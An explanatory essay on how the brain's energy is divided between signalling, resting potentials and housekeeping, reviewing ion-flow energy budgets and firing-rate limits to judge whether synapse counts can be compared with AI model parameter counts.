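# How brains divide energy and space between signalling and maintenance, and what this means for comparisons with artificial neural networks

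## The brain's energy supply and the meaning of signalling and maintenance

People often compare brains with artificial neural networks by counting their parts. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, the cells that carry electrical signals, which pass signals to one another at junctions called synapses. AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* lists 1 to 5 × 10¹⁴ synapses for adults and 10¹⁵ for a three-year-old. An artificial neural network is a program that turns inputs into outputs through layers of simple arithmetic units. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and most of them are weights, which set how strongly one unit affects another (Our World in Data, *Parameters in notable artificial intelligence systems*, 2026). The largest models have billions or trillions of parameters. People compare this total with the number of synapses in a brain because a weight resembles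 the strength of a synapse.

*Physical Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on building very large models directly into hardware, starts from the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses and adds that a biological neuron behaves in far more complex ways than an artificial one. It suggests that human-level intelligence may take 10¹⁵ parameters, or perhaps 10¹⁸ or 10²¹, compared with about 10¹² in current thinking. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, drew a different conclusion from similar figures. In a remark that Hacker News user throwup238 quoted, he compared the brain's 100 trillion connections with at most a trillion in the language models of the time. He said that GPT-4 nevertheless knew hundreds of times more than any one person, so perhaps it had the better learning algorithm.

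Other people object that the count for the brain is too high. They argue that much of a brain only keeps itself alive, so the number of neurons or synapses that do anything like computing must be far smaller. Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take To Think?* seems to support this view, describing a growing understanding that most of the brain's function "goes to maintenance". The argument works only if maintenance means work that processes no information, and if a share of the brain's energy translates into a share of its neurons or synapses.

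### From glucose to ATP

*The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human brain makes up about 2% of body weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. At the peak of early childhood development, the brain uses up to half of the body's basic energy needs. The paper puts the adult brain's power use at about 17 watts, while *More than MACs* (2025), which compares brains with AI hardware, uses the rounder figure of 20. If the brain's share is 20%, these figures imply that the whole body uses roughly 85 to 100 watts at rest.

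Nearly all of this energy arrives as glucose in the blood. Transporter proteins carry the glucose across the capillary walls and into cells, which use it to make adenosine triphosphate (ATP), the molecule that supplies usable energy inside them. The first stage, glycolysis, splits each glucose molecule and yields two ATP. The fragments then enter a cycle of reactions that yields two more and strips off electrons. In the last stage, the electrons pass along a chain of proteins to oxygen, which produces another 26 or 28 ATP, for a total of 30 to 32 per molecule of glucose. Without oxygen, a cell gets only the two ATP from glycolysis.

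A cell gets energy from ATP by splitting off one of the molecule's three phosphate groups, and then has to attach a new one before the molecule can be used again. The brain stores very little fuel, so the blood has to deliver it continuously. Astrocytes, a kind of glia (the non-neuronal cells that supply, insulate, clean and regulate neurons), hold a small store of glycogen, which they can turn back into glucose. Richardson (2019), in *How Much Energy Does the Brain Use?*, reports the zoologist Simon Laughlin's explanation for why the brain stores so little. His explanation is that cells full of fuel would push neurons apart, so signals would have to travel further and would use more energy.

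### The path of one signal

Even at rest, a neuron holds a voltage across its membrane, called the resting potential. Sodium is more concentrated outside the cell and potassium inside, and both leak across the membrane. The sodium-potassium pump, a membrane protein, counters this leak by moving three sodium ions out and two potassium ions in for each ATP it uses.

When incoming signals shift the voltage far enough, channels in the membrane open and sodium rushes in. The voltage reverses for an instant, then potassium flows out and the voltage returns to its resting level. This pulse, called an action potential or spike, travels down the axon, the fibre that carries a neuron's output. White matter consists mostly of long axons, many of them wrapped in myelin, a fatty insulation. Grey matter contains the cell bodies, the synapses, the shorter local axons and the dendrites, which are the branches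 where a neuron receives its inputs.

The spike itself runs on the ion gradients that the pump has already built up. According to Hutchins, in *Energy Allocation*, an axon could fire an estimated 150 spikes on its existing sodium gradient. The pump uses ATP afterwards, when it removes the sodium that entered during the spike.

At the end of the axon, the spike opens calcium channels. Calcium is about 10,000 times more concentrated outside the neuron than inside, so it flows in and makes synaptic vesicles, small sacs of transmitter, fuse with the membrane and release their contents. In the cerebral cortex the transmitter is usually glutamate. The neuron then uses energy to remove the calcium and to recycle the vesicles. One way to remove calcium is to let in three sodium ions for each calcium ion that leaves. The sodium pump then removes those three sodium ions, so *Updated energy budgets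 for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum* (Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell, 2012) counts one ATP used per calcium ion. To recycle a vesicle, the neuron must retrieve its membrane and refill it with transmitter. A second kind of pump uses ATP to push protons into the vesicle, and the resulting gradient drives the transmitter in, as *Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors* describes.

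Glutamate crosses the synapse and binds to receptors on the next neuron, opening channels there. Sodium flows in, along with some calcium, and this receiving current pushes the second neuron towards a spike. The pump has to remove this sodium too. Howarth and colleagues calculate that receiving currents use more energy than any other signalling process in the cerebral cortex. Synapses that inhibit the next neuron use far less, because they work mainly through chloride. Restoring a chloride gradient takes less than 1% of the energy needed for an equal change in sodium, so Howarth and colleagues left it out of their calculation.

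The glutamate is toxic to neurons if it lingers, so astrocytes absorb it and convert it to glutamine, which neurons take back to make more transmitter. Each glutamine molecule brings sodium in with it, and the pump again has to expel that sodium. Although the steps differ, most of the ATP they use goes to moving sodium out of cells.

### Where the resting potential belongs

Signalling energy is the energy that cells use to send, receive and reset these electrical and chemical signals. Maintenance, which researchers often call housekeeping, is the work that keeps a cell intact whether or not it signals. *Non-signalling energy use in the developing rat brain* (Engl, Jolivet and colleagues, 2016) describes it as the scaffold on which signalling, plasticity and the encoding of memory can occur. Much of this work consists of replacing the cell's components. For example, the cell's internal skeleton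 contains filaments of the protein actin, which continually gain units at one end and lose them at the other, and each unit uses one ATP in the process. Cells also rebuild a second set of fibres, called microtubules, renew the lipids in their membranes and make new proteins.

These definitions don't make clear whether maintaining the resting potential counts as signalling. Neurons use energy for it whether they are silent or active. Attwell and Laughlin, in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain* (2001), counted it as signalling, and so did Howarth and colleagues. Jamadar and colleagues put it under non-signalling, next to housekeeping. *The Relationship between Sparseness and Energy Consumption of Neural Networks* partly avoids the choice by treating the energy used for the resting potentials of neurons and glia as a fixed amount, to which spikes add a variable amount.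 An experiment's method can also classify it implicitly. Engl and colleagues cite work in which blocking the sodium-potassium pump left about 45% of the brain's energy use unaffected, and they call this remainder non-signalling. Since the same pump maintains the resting potential, this method counts the resting potential as signalling.

Counting the resting potential as signalling greatly changes the totals. In Howarth and colleagues' budget for the cerebral cortex, which assumes that housekeeping takes 25% of all energy, signalling takes 75% with the resting potential included and 60% without it. For the cortex of the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain, the figures are 62% and 28%. The gap is widest in white matter, where Jamadar and colleagues assign 18% of the energy to signalling and 58% to resting potentials. Counting both as signalling would give 76%.

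There is a decent case for each convention. The case for maintenance is that the leak continues whether or not the neuron ever fires, and animal cells that never fire also pump out sodium, partly because they would otherwise swell. The case for signalling is that neurons have far more membrane to keep charged than other cells do, because they reach out to other neurons. *The Energy Homeostasis Principle* puts a neuron's surface at up to 10,000 times that of an average cell. The granule cell of the cerebellum is tiny but has an axon about 4.5 millimetres long, which it needs only to send signals. Howarth and colleagues calculate that 71% of what they count as the granule cell's signalling energy goes on the resting potential.

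The two sides seem to be answering different questions. One is how much energy a brain would save by falling silent. On that question, the energy used for the resting potential counts as maintenance, because a silent brain would still use it. The other is how much more energy a brain uses than the same mass of ordinary tissue, in which case most of the energy used for the resting potential counts as signalling. Neither question is the correct one in general, so a percentage for "signalling" means little unless the reader knows which convention its author used.

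The percentages also depend on which total is used. In Howarth and colleagues' estimate for the cerebral cortex, resting potentials use 20% of signalling energy but 15% of total energy, which includes housekeeping. Looser wording causes larger errors. Quanta Magazine attributes at least half of the brain's energy to membrane potentials, which it describes as the stable voltages that keep a neuron primed to fire. That share is plausible for all ion pumping together, including the pumping that follows spikes and receiving currents, but it is more than three times too high for the resting potential of the cerebral cortex alone.

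Synaptic vesicles raise the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Pulido and Ryan (2021), in *Synaptic vesicle pools are a major hidden resting metabolic burden*, found that protons leak out of filled vesicles through the transporters that load the transmitter. Proton pumps have to keep replacing them, which accounts for up to 44% of the energy that a synapse uses at rest. Full vesicles are useful only for signalling, but keeping them full takes energy regardless of how many signals the synapse sends.

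### Regulating the body

Popular accounts add a further confusion, because they use "maintenance" and "homeostasis" for two unrelated things. One is the upkeep of brain cells. The other is the brain's control of the rest of the body: temperature, heart rate, breathing, blood sugar, hormones. Quanta Magazine moves from the first to the second within a paragraph, and quotes the neuroscientist Jordan Theriault as saying that, metabolically, the brain's function is "mostly spent on managing your body". (Theriault's list also includes navigating a complicated external environment, which covers a good deal of what people usually mean by thinking.)

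This view draws on research into allostasis, which Katsumi, Theriault and colleagues (2022), in *Allostasis as a core feature of hierarchical gradients in the human brain*, define as the predictive regulation of energy resources to coordinate the body's internal systems. The brain prepares for a need before it arises, whereas a thermostat responds only after the temperature has drifted. Katsumi and colleagues place this regulation at the core of human brain function. *Bridging physiology and psychology* lists the prefrontal cortex, insula, amygdala and centres in the brainstem among the regions that carry it out.

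All of these regions work by firing spikes and releasing transmitter. A brainstem neuron that helps to slow the heart goes through the steps described above and uses the same one ATP for every three sodium ions. Bodily regulation is therefore signalling, and if it turned out to use most of the brain's energy, the share for cellular maintenance would not rise. Someone comparing brains with AI systems might still want to exclude the neurons that run the body, because a language model has no body to regulate. That would be a claim about what the signals are for, which an ATP budget cannot test because it measures only the energy they use.

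Demanding mental tasks raise the brain's energy use by only about 5%. Counting all the rest as maintenance would be a similar mistake. According to Jamadar and colleagues, the rest also includes neural activity unrelated to the task, such as memory consolidation.

### Shares of energy, volume and cells

Every neuron that fires also renews its own cytoskeleton and membranes. So if a quarter of the energy in a piece of cortex goes on housekeeping, under an agreed definition, that quarter is spread across all the cells and does not reduce the number of neurons available for signalling.

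Even where one can divide energy between whole cells, it is not proportional to their numbers. Howarth and colleagues calculate that each Purkinje cell, a large output neuron of the cerebellar cortex, uses about 8.2 billion ATP molecules a second, against 132 million for a granule cell. Granule cells outnumber Purkinje cells 274 to 1, but together they use only about 4.5 times as much signalling energy (67% of this tissue's total, against 15%). Glia show a mismatch too. BrainFacts' *How Many Neurons Are in the Brain?* gives about as many glia as neurons in the human brain, whereas *Dysregulation of Astrocyte Ion Homeostasis and Its Relevance for Stroke-Induced Brain Damage* puts the energy needs of astrocytes, one of the main kinds of glia, at only 5 to 10% of the energy budget of neural activity.

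Dividing the brain by volume gives a different result from dividing it by energy. Richardson reports that white matter uses about 20 to 25% as much energy as grey matter. If that ratio holds for equal volumes, tissue that was half white and half grey would spend about four fifths of its energy in the grey half. The white half would still consist largely of axons, which carry signals over long distances. It would therefore count as signalling tissue by volume, even though more than 80% of the energy it uses is non-signalling under the convention of Jamadar and colleagues.

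## Energy budgets calculated from ion flows

A brain scan can show how much glucose a region uses, but not which processes use it. To divide up the total, researchers count the ions that cross the membrane at each step of signalling, calculate the ATP needed to pump them back, and multiply by how often each step happens. Attwell and Laughlin published the first systematic budget of this kind in 2001, using anatomical data and electrical recordings from rodents, and most later budgets revise or extend theirs.

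### The cost of one spike

A cell membrane stores charge like a capacitor. To change the voltage across it, ions have to carry in a charge equal to the membrane's capacitance times the change in voltage. Dividing that charge by the charge on one sodium ion gives the minimum number of sodium ions needed to produce a spike.

Real neurons let in more than this minimum. Potassium channels begin to open before all the sodium channels have closed, and the potassium that leaves cancels some of the charge that the sodium brings in. More sodium then has to enter for the voltage to reach the same peak. The overlap factor is the ratio of actual sodium entry to the minimum. Since the sodium-potassium pump removes three sodium ions per ATP, the full formula is:

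ATP per spike = (k × C × A × ΔV) ÷ (3 × e)

Here k is the overlap factor, C the capacitance per unit area of membrane, A the area, ΔV the change in voltage, and e the charge on one ion (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs).

Attwell and Laughlin applied this to each part of a typical neuron in the rodent cortex. Its axon, including all its branches, is about 4 centimetres long within the grey matter and 0.3 micrometres thick. With a capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre and a voltage change of 100 millivolts, the axon needs at least 236 million sodium ions. The cell body needs another 12 million and the dendrites 39 million, because a spike changes the dendrites' voltage by only about half as much, for a total of 288 million ions.

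They used an overlap factor of 4, which Alan Hodgkin had estimated in 1975 for the squid giant axon. This raised sodium entry to 1.15 billion ions per spike and energy use to 384 million ATP per spike, 82% of it in the axon. They left out the part of the axon that runs through white matter, so the budget covers only grey matter.

### From one spike to a gram of cortex

A spike also triggers transmitter release. Attwell and Laughlin calculated the energy this uses for one vesicle, which holds about 4,000 molecules of glutamate. About 410,000 sodium ions enter the next neuron, both through the channels that the glutamate opens and as calcium that also enters is removed. Pumping the sodium out takes 137,000 ATP, and chemical signals inside the receiving cell take about 3,000 more. Removing the calcium that triggered the release takes 12,000, and recovering and repacking the glutamate takes 11,000.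 The machinery that fuses and retrieves the vesicle is elaborate but involves few molecules, and they estimated that it uses a few hundred ATP each way. The total is about 164,000 ATP per vesicle.

A spike reaches about 8,000 boutons, the swellings where the axon releases transmitter. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that each bouton has a 0.25 probability of releasing a vesicle, which gives 2,000 vesicles and 328 million ATP per spike, slightly less than they calculated for the spike itself.

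They calculated the resting potential from the neuron's input resistance, R, a measure of how little the membrane leaks. At rest, the pump has to match the leak of both ions, three sodium for every two potassium. This gives:

ATP per second = 1 ÷ {e × R × [3/(V_Na − V) + 2/(V − V_K)]}

V is the resting voltage (−70 millivolts), and V_Na (+50 millivolts) and V_K (−100 millivolts) are the voltages at which sodium and potassium have no net flow. With these values and a resistance of 200 million ohms, a neuron uses 342 million ATP molecules a second. A glial cell, which leaks less, uses 102 million. The cortex has about one glial cell per neuron, so the two together use 444 million.

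The last ingredient is the firing rate. Average rates in freely moving rats ranged from 1.5 to 4 spikes a second (4 hertz) across studies and brain areas, and Attwell and Laughlin took the top of the range. The total for each neuron, with its glial cell, is then:

4 × (3.84 × 10⁸ + 3.28 × 10⁸) + 4.44 × 10⁸ = 3.29 × 10⁹ ATP per second

A gram of rodent cortex contains about 9.2 × 10⁷ neurons. Multiplying the number of ATP molecules each neuron uses per second by that number and by 60, then dividing by the 6.02 × 10²³ molecules in a mole, gives about 30 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Measurements of glucose use in rat cortex correspond to 33 to 50 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Spikes account for 47% of the calculated total, the effects of glutamate on the receiving neuron for 34%, and resting potentials for 13%. Calcium entry before glutamate release accounts for about 3%,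 as does glutamate recycling.

The total calculated from ion counts came close to the measured total, which was a considerable success. This agreement was weaker support for the individual items, because an overestimate of one can offset an underestimate of another. Published values for the current at a single cortical synapse differed by more than a factor of ten, and Attwell and Laughlin chose a value using more reliable data from other parts of the brain. They also had no direct measurement of sodium entry in the very thin axons that accounted for most of their estimate of the energy used by spikes.

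### A smaller cost for spikes

The overlap factor turned out to be much too high for mammals. In *Energy-efficient action potentials in hippocampal mossy fibers*, Alle, Roth and Geiger (2009) found that sodium entry in thin, unmyelinated axons of the rat hippocampus was only 1.3 times the minimum, because the sodium current dies away quickly and the potassium current starts late. Carter and Bean (2009) found a ratio of 1.24 in the pyramidal neurons of the cortex, its main excitatory cells. Sengupta, Stemmler and colleagues (2010) found in computer models that changing the overlap can raise the energy used more than tenfold without changing the spike's height or width.

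Howarth and colleagues used a factor of 1.24 in the cortical budget and left the rest of the method unchanged. This reduced the ATP used per spike from 384 million molecules to about 119 million, and the signalling total from 30 to 20.4 micromoles of ATP per gram per minute. Receptors on the receiving neuron now account for 50% of signalling energy, spikes for 21% and resting potentials for 20%. The receptors' share rose from 34% because the total fell, while the amount of ATP they use stayed the same.

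The energy saving behind the correction comes from the timing of the ion channels, though reviews sometimes give the wrong reason. Faria-Pereira and Morais (2022), in *Synapses*, attribute the correction to the myelin on vertebrate axons. But Attwell and Laughlin had modelled axons without myelin, and Alle and colleagues found the saving in unmyelinated axons too.

An older check compares the budget with the distribution of mitochondria, and the revised budget fits less well overall. Mitochondria make most of a cell's ATP, so they should be most plentiful where a neuron uses the most energy. In the visual cortex, 62% of them are in dendrites and 36% in axons and their terminals. Attwell and Laughlin had calculated that roughly the same compartments use 53% and 42% of the energy. With the lower estimate of energy per spike, those figures become about 69% and 22%. Mitochondria are only a rough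 guide to energy use, but the revised budget may miss some energy use in axons or terminals.

### The 25% for housekeeping

The calculation so far doesn't include the energy used for maintenance, so Attwell and Laughlin took that figure from earlier experiments. These had found, in whole brains and in slices containing both grey and white matter, that coma or blocking the sodium-potassium pump roughly halves energy use, leaving about 10 micromoles per gram per minute. Attwell and Laughlin assumed that maintenance uses the same amount per gram in grey matter as in this mixed tissue. Adding 10 to their calculated 30 gave 40, which is in the middle of the measured range, with a quarter of it going to maintenance.

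Howarth and colleagues cut the signalling total to 20.4 micromoles but kept housekeeping at 25% of the overall budget. They assumed that housekeeping uses a third as much energy as signalling, or about 6.8 micromoles. Lowering the estimate for spikes therefore also lowered the estimate for housekeeping tasks such as protein renewal and transport inside cells, although using less energy on spikes should not slow protein renewal. If they had kept the original 10 micromoles for housekeeping, its share would have been 33%.

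Another way to estimate housekeeping is to subtract the calculated signalling energy from the measured total. Subtracting 20.4 from 33 to 50 leaves between 38% and 59% of the total. This is probably an overestimate, because it includes any signalling that the calculation missed. Howarth and colleagues gave a range of 25% to 50% for housekeeping and said that their lower total would allow more than 25%. The familiar "three quarters for signalling" is therefore much less certain than the relative energy use of spikes and synapses. A direct figure has to come from experiments such as those in which Engl and colleagues blocked housekeeping processes in brain slices.

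### Firing rate and release probability

Spikes and synapses use energy each time a neuron fires, while maintaining the resting potential uses it continuously. Changing the firing rate therefore changes both the total energy use and the share that goes to each. The table applies the overlap factor of 1.24 to Attwell and Laughlin's other figures and varies the firing rate and the probability of release. It omits housekeeping, and "synapses" covers everything from calcium entry to glutamate recycling.

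| Spikes per second | Release probability | Signalling energy (µmol ATP/g/min) | Spikes | Synapses | Resting potentials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 8 | 13% | 37% | 50% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 11 | 10% | 54% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.1 | 13 | 33% | 36% | 31% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 20 | 21% | 59% | 20% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 32 | 13% | 74% | 13% |
| 8 | 0.25 | 37 | 24% | 65% | 11% |

Resting potentials use half of the signalling energy when neurons fire once a second, but only a fifth when they fire four times a second. Anyone who counts the resting potential as maintenance would therefore conclude that a cortex firing at the lower rate is mostly maintaining itself, even though its cells and connections are the same at both rates. Choosing four spikes a second, the top of the observed range, makes the share spent on resting potentials smaller. Attwell and Laughlin also worried that electrodes tend to miss neurons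 that rarely fire, which would make the true average rate even lower.

In real neurons, release probability varies with firing rate. In cortical neurons it is about 0.5 to 0.64 at low rates and may fall by more than half above 5 hertz. Synapses therefore use less energy per spike at higher firing rates, which makes total energy use less sensitive to firing rate than in the rows that fix release probability at 0.25.

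*Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* argues that the early budget concluded that spikes use more energy than synapses because it assumed too low a release probability. That may well be part of the explanation, but the lower overlap factor is enough by itself to reverse the order, as the row for 4 hertz and 0.25 shows.

The share of energy spent on signalling also changes with behaviour. In the whisker area of the rodent cortex, neurons fire about 3.8 times a second during sleep and 7.8 times when the animal runs through a textured environment. Howarth and colleagues expect spikes and synapses there to use about half as much energy during sleep, while resting potentials and housekeeping use the same amount.

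### A different balance in the cerebellum

The cerebellum spends a much larger share of its signalling energy on resting potentials at ordinary firing rates. Howarth and colleagues calculated a separate energy budget for each of its cell types, using that type's shape, firing rate and overlap factor. In the cerebellar cortex, resting potentials take 54% of signalling energy, receptors 22% and spikes 17%. The tiny granule cells account for most of this difference, because each receives only about four excitatory inputs but has to maintain the resting potential along its long axon. A Purkinje cell, which has about 26,000 active inputs and fires rapidly, spends 52% of its signalling energy on spikes, 38% on receptors and 9% on its resting potential.

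For the cerebellum, the calculated total for signalling is 12.8 micromoles per gram per minute, and measured total energy use is 20.5. Howarth and colleagues attributed the difference, 38% of the total, to housekeeping. They did not obtain their 25% figure for the cerebral cortex by subtraction, so the gap between the two percentages is not evidence that cerebellar cells need more energy for housekeeping.

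The cerebellar budget depends heavily on how leaky the granule cell's axon is. If it leaked as much per unit area as the cell body, signalling alone would use 44.9 micromoles, more than twice the measured total, so Howarth and colleagues used a lower leak based on measurements in the hippocampus. The number of working synapses is another large uncertainty. They assumed that 85% of the synapses from granule cells onto Purkinje cells fall silent after learning because they release no glutamate. If all of these synapses were active, signalling would use 38% more energy. Synapses counted under a microscope include silent ones, which add almost nothing to the signalling budget.

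Firing rates affect energy use less in the cerebellar cortex, and the effect depends on which cells fire. Doubling the granule cells' firing rate raises total energy use by 17%, while doubling the Purkinje cells' rate raises it by only 8%. Most of the energy goes to handling input, with 53% used to recode incoming signals in the granule cells and 32% to carry the result to the Purkinje cells. The Purkinje cells' own work uses the other 15%, although they are the tissue's only output. A region's energy use can therefore be a poor guide to how much signal it sends to other regions.

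### A limit on firing in the human cortex

Human neurons are larger and further apart than rat neurons, but the density of synapses is about the same, so each neuron has more synapses and each spike uses more energy. Lennie (2003), in *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, scaled Attwell and Laughlin's figures to a neuron with 17,500 synapses, 100 millimetres of axon within the grey matter and 10 millimetres of dendrites. If half of the synapses release transmitter with each spike, a spike uses 2.4 billion ATP molecules, 3.3 times the rodent figure.

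Attwell and Laughlin had calculated energy use from a firing rate. Lennie instead calculated the firing rate from the energy available. Scans show that the human cortex uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute, which yields 12 micromoles of ATP. For 475 grams of cortex, that is 3.4 × 10²¹ ATP molecules a minute. Lennie assigned half of this, 1.7 × 10²¹, to the sodium-potassium pump, based on experiments that block the pump. Maintaining resting potentials uses 1.3 × 10²¹. That leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ for the ion movements of all spikes in 19 billion neurons, enough for each neuron to fire an average of 0.16 times per second, or about once every six seconds.

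By Lennie's figures, the cortex would use more energy than the whole brain normally does if its neurons averaged 1.8 spikes a second, and more than the whole body does if they averaged 13. AI Impacts' *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* adopts his estimate of 0.16 spikes a second and concludes that cortical neurons are unlikely to average much more than one.

The general conclusion that average rates must be low is more reliable than the exact limit. Lennie calculates the energy available for spikes as the small difference between two large quantities, so modest errors in either change the limit a lot. If the pump takes 40% of the energy instead of 50%, the limit drops to 0.02 spikes a second, and if it takes 60%, the limit rises to 0.30. Glucose use of 0.60 micromoles, the highest value in the literature, would raise it to 0.51. When Lennie combined several assumptions that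 all reduce the energy each spike uses or increase the energy available, the limit reached 0.94. His budget predates the corrected overlap factor, but using 1.24 in place of 4 raises the limit only to about 0.22, because synapses already account for most of the energy a spike uses.

Lennie also estimated how many neurons could be strongly active at once. If strongly active means firing 10 spikes in a fifth of a second, the available energy supports about 1 neuron in 312, with all the others silent. For visual cortex under strong stimulation, where glucose use rises by about half, he estimated between 1 in 63 and 1 in 25.

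The limit on how many neurons can fire hard at the same moment does not mean that only a small fraction of neurons compute, because different neurons can be active as the task changes. Silent neurons can also help to carry information. Attwell and Laughlin illustrated this with a code for 100 different conditions. If a single active neuron represents each condition, the brain needs 100 neurons. If a pair of active neurons represents each condition, it needs only 15, because 15 neurons form 105 different pairs. A pair identifies the condition only because the other 13 neurons are quiet. Suppose that maintaining a neuron's resting potential uses energy R and its activity uses an extra A. The first code uses 100R + A and the second 15R + 2A, so if R and A are equal, the second uses about a sixth of the energy. For neurons that signal at 4 hertz, Attwell and Laughlin calculated that energy use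 is lowest when about 15% of a group is active at a time.

### Grey and white matter in humans

*Evaluating the gray and white matter energy budgets of human brain function* (Yu, Herman and colleagues, 2018) combined an ion-based calculation with measurements of metabolism in humans and rats. It found that signalling, excluding resting potentials, takes about 70% of the energy in the awake, resting cortex of both species. Excitatory neurons use most of the total, while inhibitory neurons and glia together use 15 to 20%.

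Jamadar and colleagues break down the 70% for grey matter into 49% for synaptic transmission, 9% for spikes, 8% for calcium entry before transmitter release, and 4% for recycling transmitter. Resting potentials use 20% and housekeeping 11% (the total is 101% because of rounding). Signalling in white matter, excluding resting potentials, uses only 18%. White matter has few synapses, but its axons still have to stay charged along their whole length.

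Yu and colleagues also estimated the rate of signalling in the human cortex, partly from magnetic resonance measurements that follow labelled carbon through the brain's chemistry. Their estimate was about 1.2 hertz, roughly a quarter of the rate in rats but more than seven times Lennie's limit. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the share of energy available for pumping. Lennie set aside half of the cortex's energy for processes other than the pump, whereas Yu and colleagues allotted only 11% to housekeeping. Lennie's calculation gives nearly one spike a second if 89% replaces his 50% and the overlap factor is corrected. His 50% may be too low for grey matter, since Attwell and Laughlin found that the same figure came from whole brains and from slices that included white matter.

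### The resting potential on each side of the line

In the grey matter budget of Yu and colleagues, signalling takes 70% of the energy and maintenance about 30% if the resting potential is counted as maintenance, but the split is roughly 90% to 10% if it is counted as signalling. The figures below show the same recalculation for the other budgets, all as shares of total energy.

| Budget | Signalling without resting potentials | Resting potentials | Everything else | Signalling with resting potentials |
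|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attwell and Laughlin, rodent cortex | 65% | 10% | 25% | 75% |
| Howarth and colleagues, rodent cortex | 60% | 15% | 25% | 75% |
| Howarth and colleagues, rodent cerebellar cortex | 28% | 34% | 38% | 62% |
| Lennie, human cortex | 13% | 38% | 49% | 51% |
| Yu and colleagues, human grey matter | 70% | 20% | 11% | 90% |
| Yu and colleagues, human white matter | 18% | 58% | 24% | 76% |

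The two budgets for the human cortex are the furthest apart, at 13% and 70% without resting potentials. Moving resting potentials between categories narrows the gap but doesn't close it, because the budgets also differ in firing rates and in the energy left for everything else. Both rodent cortex budgets give 75%, but this agreement isn't independent, because Howarth and colleagues took the 25% for housekeeping from the earlier work.

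### The cost of inhibition and other recent revisions

For simplicity, Attwell and Laughlin treated every cortical neuron as excitatory, since about 90% of the cells and synapses are. They estimated that if reversing the chloride currents at inhibitory synapses took no energy, the total would fall by only 3%. Inhibitory neurons still need energy to maintain their resting potentials, fire spikes and respond to excitatory inputs. In the cerebellar cortex they use 25% of the signalling energy, and Golgi cells, one of the inhibitory types, use 73% of their signalling energy on the receptors through which they receive input.

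*Direct energy consumption by inhibitory GABAA receptors*, a review from July 2026, questions whether inhibitory currents use as little energy as the budgets assume. Chloride normally has little tendency to flow at the resting voltage. But when excitatory input arrives at the same time as inhibition, the voltage shifts and more chloride enters, which the cell must then remove. The review also proposes that some inhibitory receptors split ATP themselves. Its evidence includes a site on the receptor that can break down ATP, and experiments in which chemicals that interfere with this reaction weakened the receptor's response. Both mechanisms could increase the energy used by inhibition, but the second is still a hypothesis, and neither yet has an ATP estimate that could go into a budget.

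The estimate for vesicles may also need to be raised. Attwell and Laughlin calculated that replacing the protons that leak from filled vesicles would add 3% to the energy needed to release each vesicle. Pulido and Ryan later found that this leak accounts for up to 44% of a resting synapse's energy use, which suggests that 3% was too low, although a share of one terminal's resting energy can't simply replace a share of the whole cortex's. Larios, Sullere and Gu (2025), in *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand*, overstate the share when they write that resting potentials and vesicle cycling take 70 to 80% of the brain's energy. In the revised cortical budget of Howarth and colleagues, those two items and the calcium entry that triggers release come to about 19% of the total.

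## The costs of communication and computation within signalling

The budgets so far divide signalling energy among spikes, receptors and resting potentials, but don't separate the energy a neuron uses to combine its inputs (computation) from the energy it uses to send the result elsewhere (communication). William Levy and Victoria Calvert separated the two for the human cortex in *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use* (2021). They estimated that computation uses about 0.1 watts of ATP and long-distance communication about 3.5 watts, 35 times as much. Their preprint, *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts* (2020), estimated 0.2 watts for computation and more than 20 times as much for communication.

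On the later figures, computation uses less than 3% of the energy spent on communication and computation combined. This share depends on a narrow definition of computation, though it seems to support the argument that little of a brain computes.

### What the audit counts

Levy and Calvert treat a neuron as estimating something from its inputs. Excitatory currents add up until the voltage reaches the threshold for a spike, and the time since the previous spike encodes the estimate. They define computation as this summation, and its energy use as the ATP needed to restore the ion gradients afterwards. Communication is everything that carries the result to other neurons: keeping the axon at its resting potential, sending spikes along it, releasing transmitter and recycling vesicles. They therefore count the energy used to maintain the axon's resting potential as signalling.

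*Brain power* (Balasubramanian, 2021), a commentary on the audit, gives an example of communication and one of computation. The optic nerve communicates when it carries visual information unchanged from the eye to the brain. A cell in the visual cortex computes when it takes in visual signals and responds to a horizontal bar, because its output differs in kind from its input.

The 0.1 watts of ATP used for computation is not directly comparable with the 17 or 20 watts that people usually quote for the brain, because those figures measure the energy in glucose. Cells lose roughly half of that energy as heat while making ATP, so a brain that takes in 17 watts of glucose has about 8 watts of ATP to use. According to *Brain power*, Levy and Calvert assign 27% of the cortex's power to growing synapses. If computation and communication make up the other 73%, the cortex uses about 4.9 watts of ATP,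 including 1.3 for synapse growth, and the rest of the brain uses about 3. Computation is then 2% of the cortex's ATP use and 0.6% of the brain's glucose energy.

The 27% includes building actin filaments, making membrane and moving materials inside cells. Earlier budgets counted much of this work as housekeeping, so the audit also draws a different boundary between maintenance and the brain's other functions.

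### Bits per joule and Landauer's limit

Levy and Calvert measured a neuron's efficiency in bits per joule, the information it produces divided by the energy it uses. One bit is enough to distinguish between two equally likely possibilities. Physics sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit, known as Landauer's limit:

E = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the absolute temperature. At body temperature, 310 kelvin, the limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Splitting one ATP molecule in a cell releases roughly 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, about 27 times as much.

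*Neural Computation at the Thermal Limit* (Levy, Berger and Fleidervish, 2014) explains that the limit applies to neurons because they erase information. A neuron stores the effect of its recent inputs as charge on its membrane, and when it fires, the voltage resets, which erases that record. In the paper's example, moving a membrane with a capacitance of 300 picofarads from −66 to −50 millivolts takes about 2.7 × 10⁻¹³ joules. If each spike conveys six bits, that is 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules per bit, more than 15 million times the limit. Inhibition and leaks raise the energy about a hundredfold.

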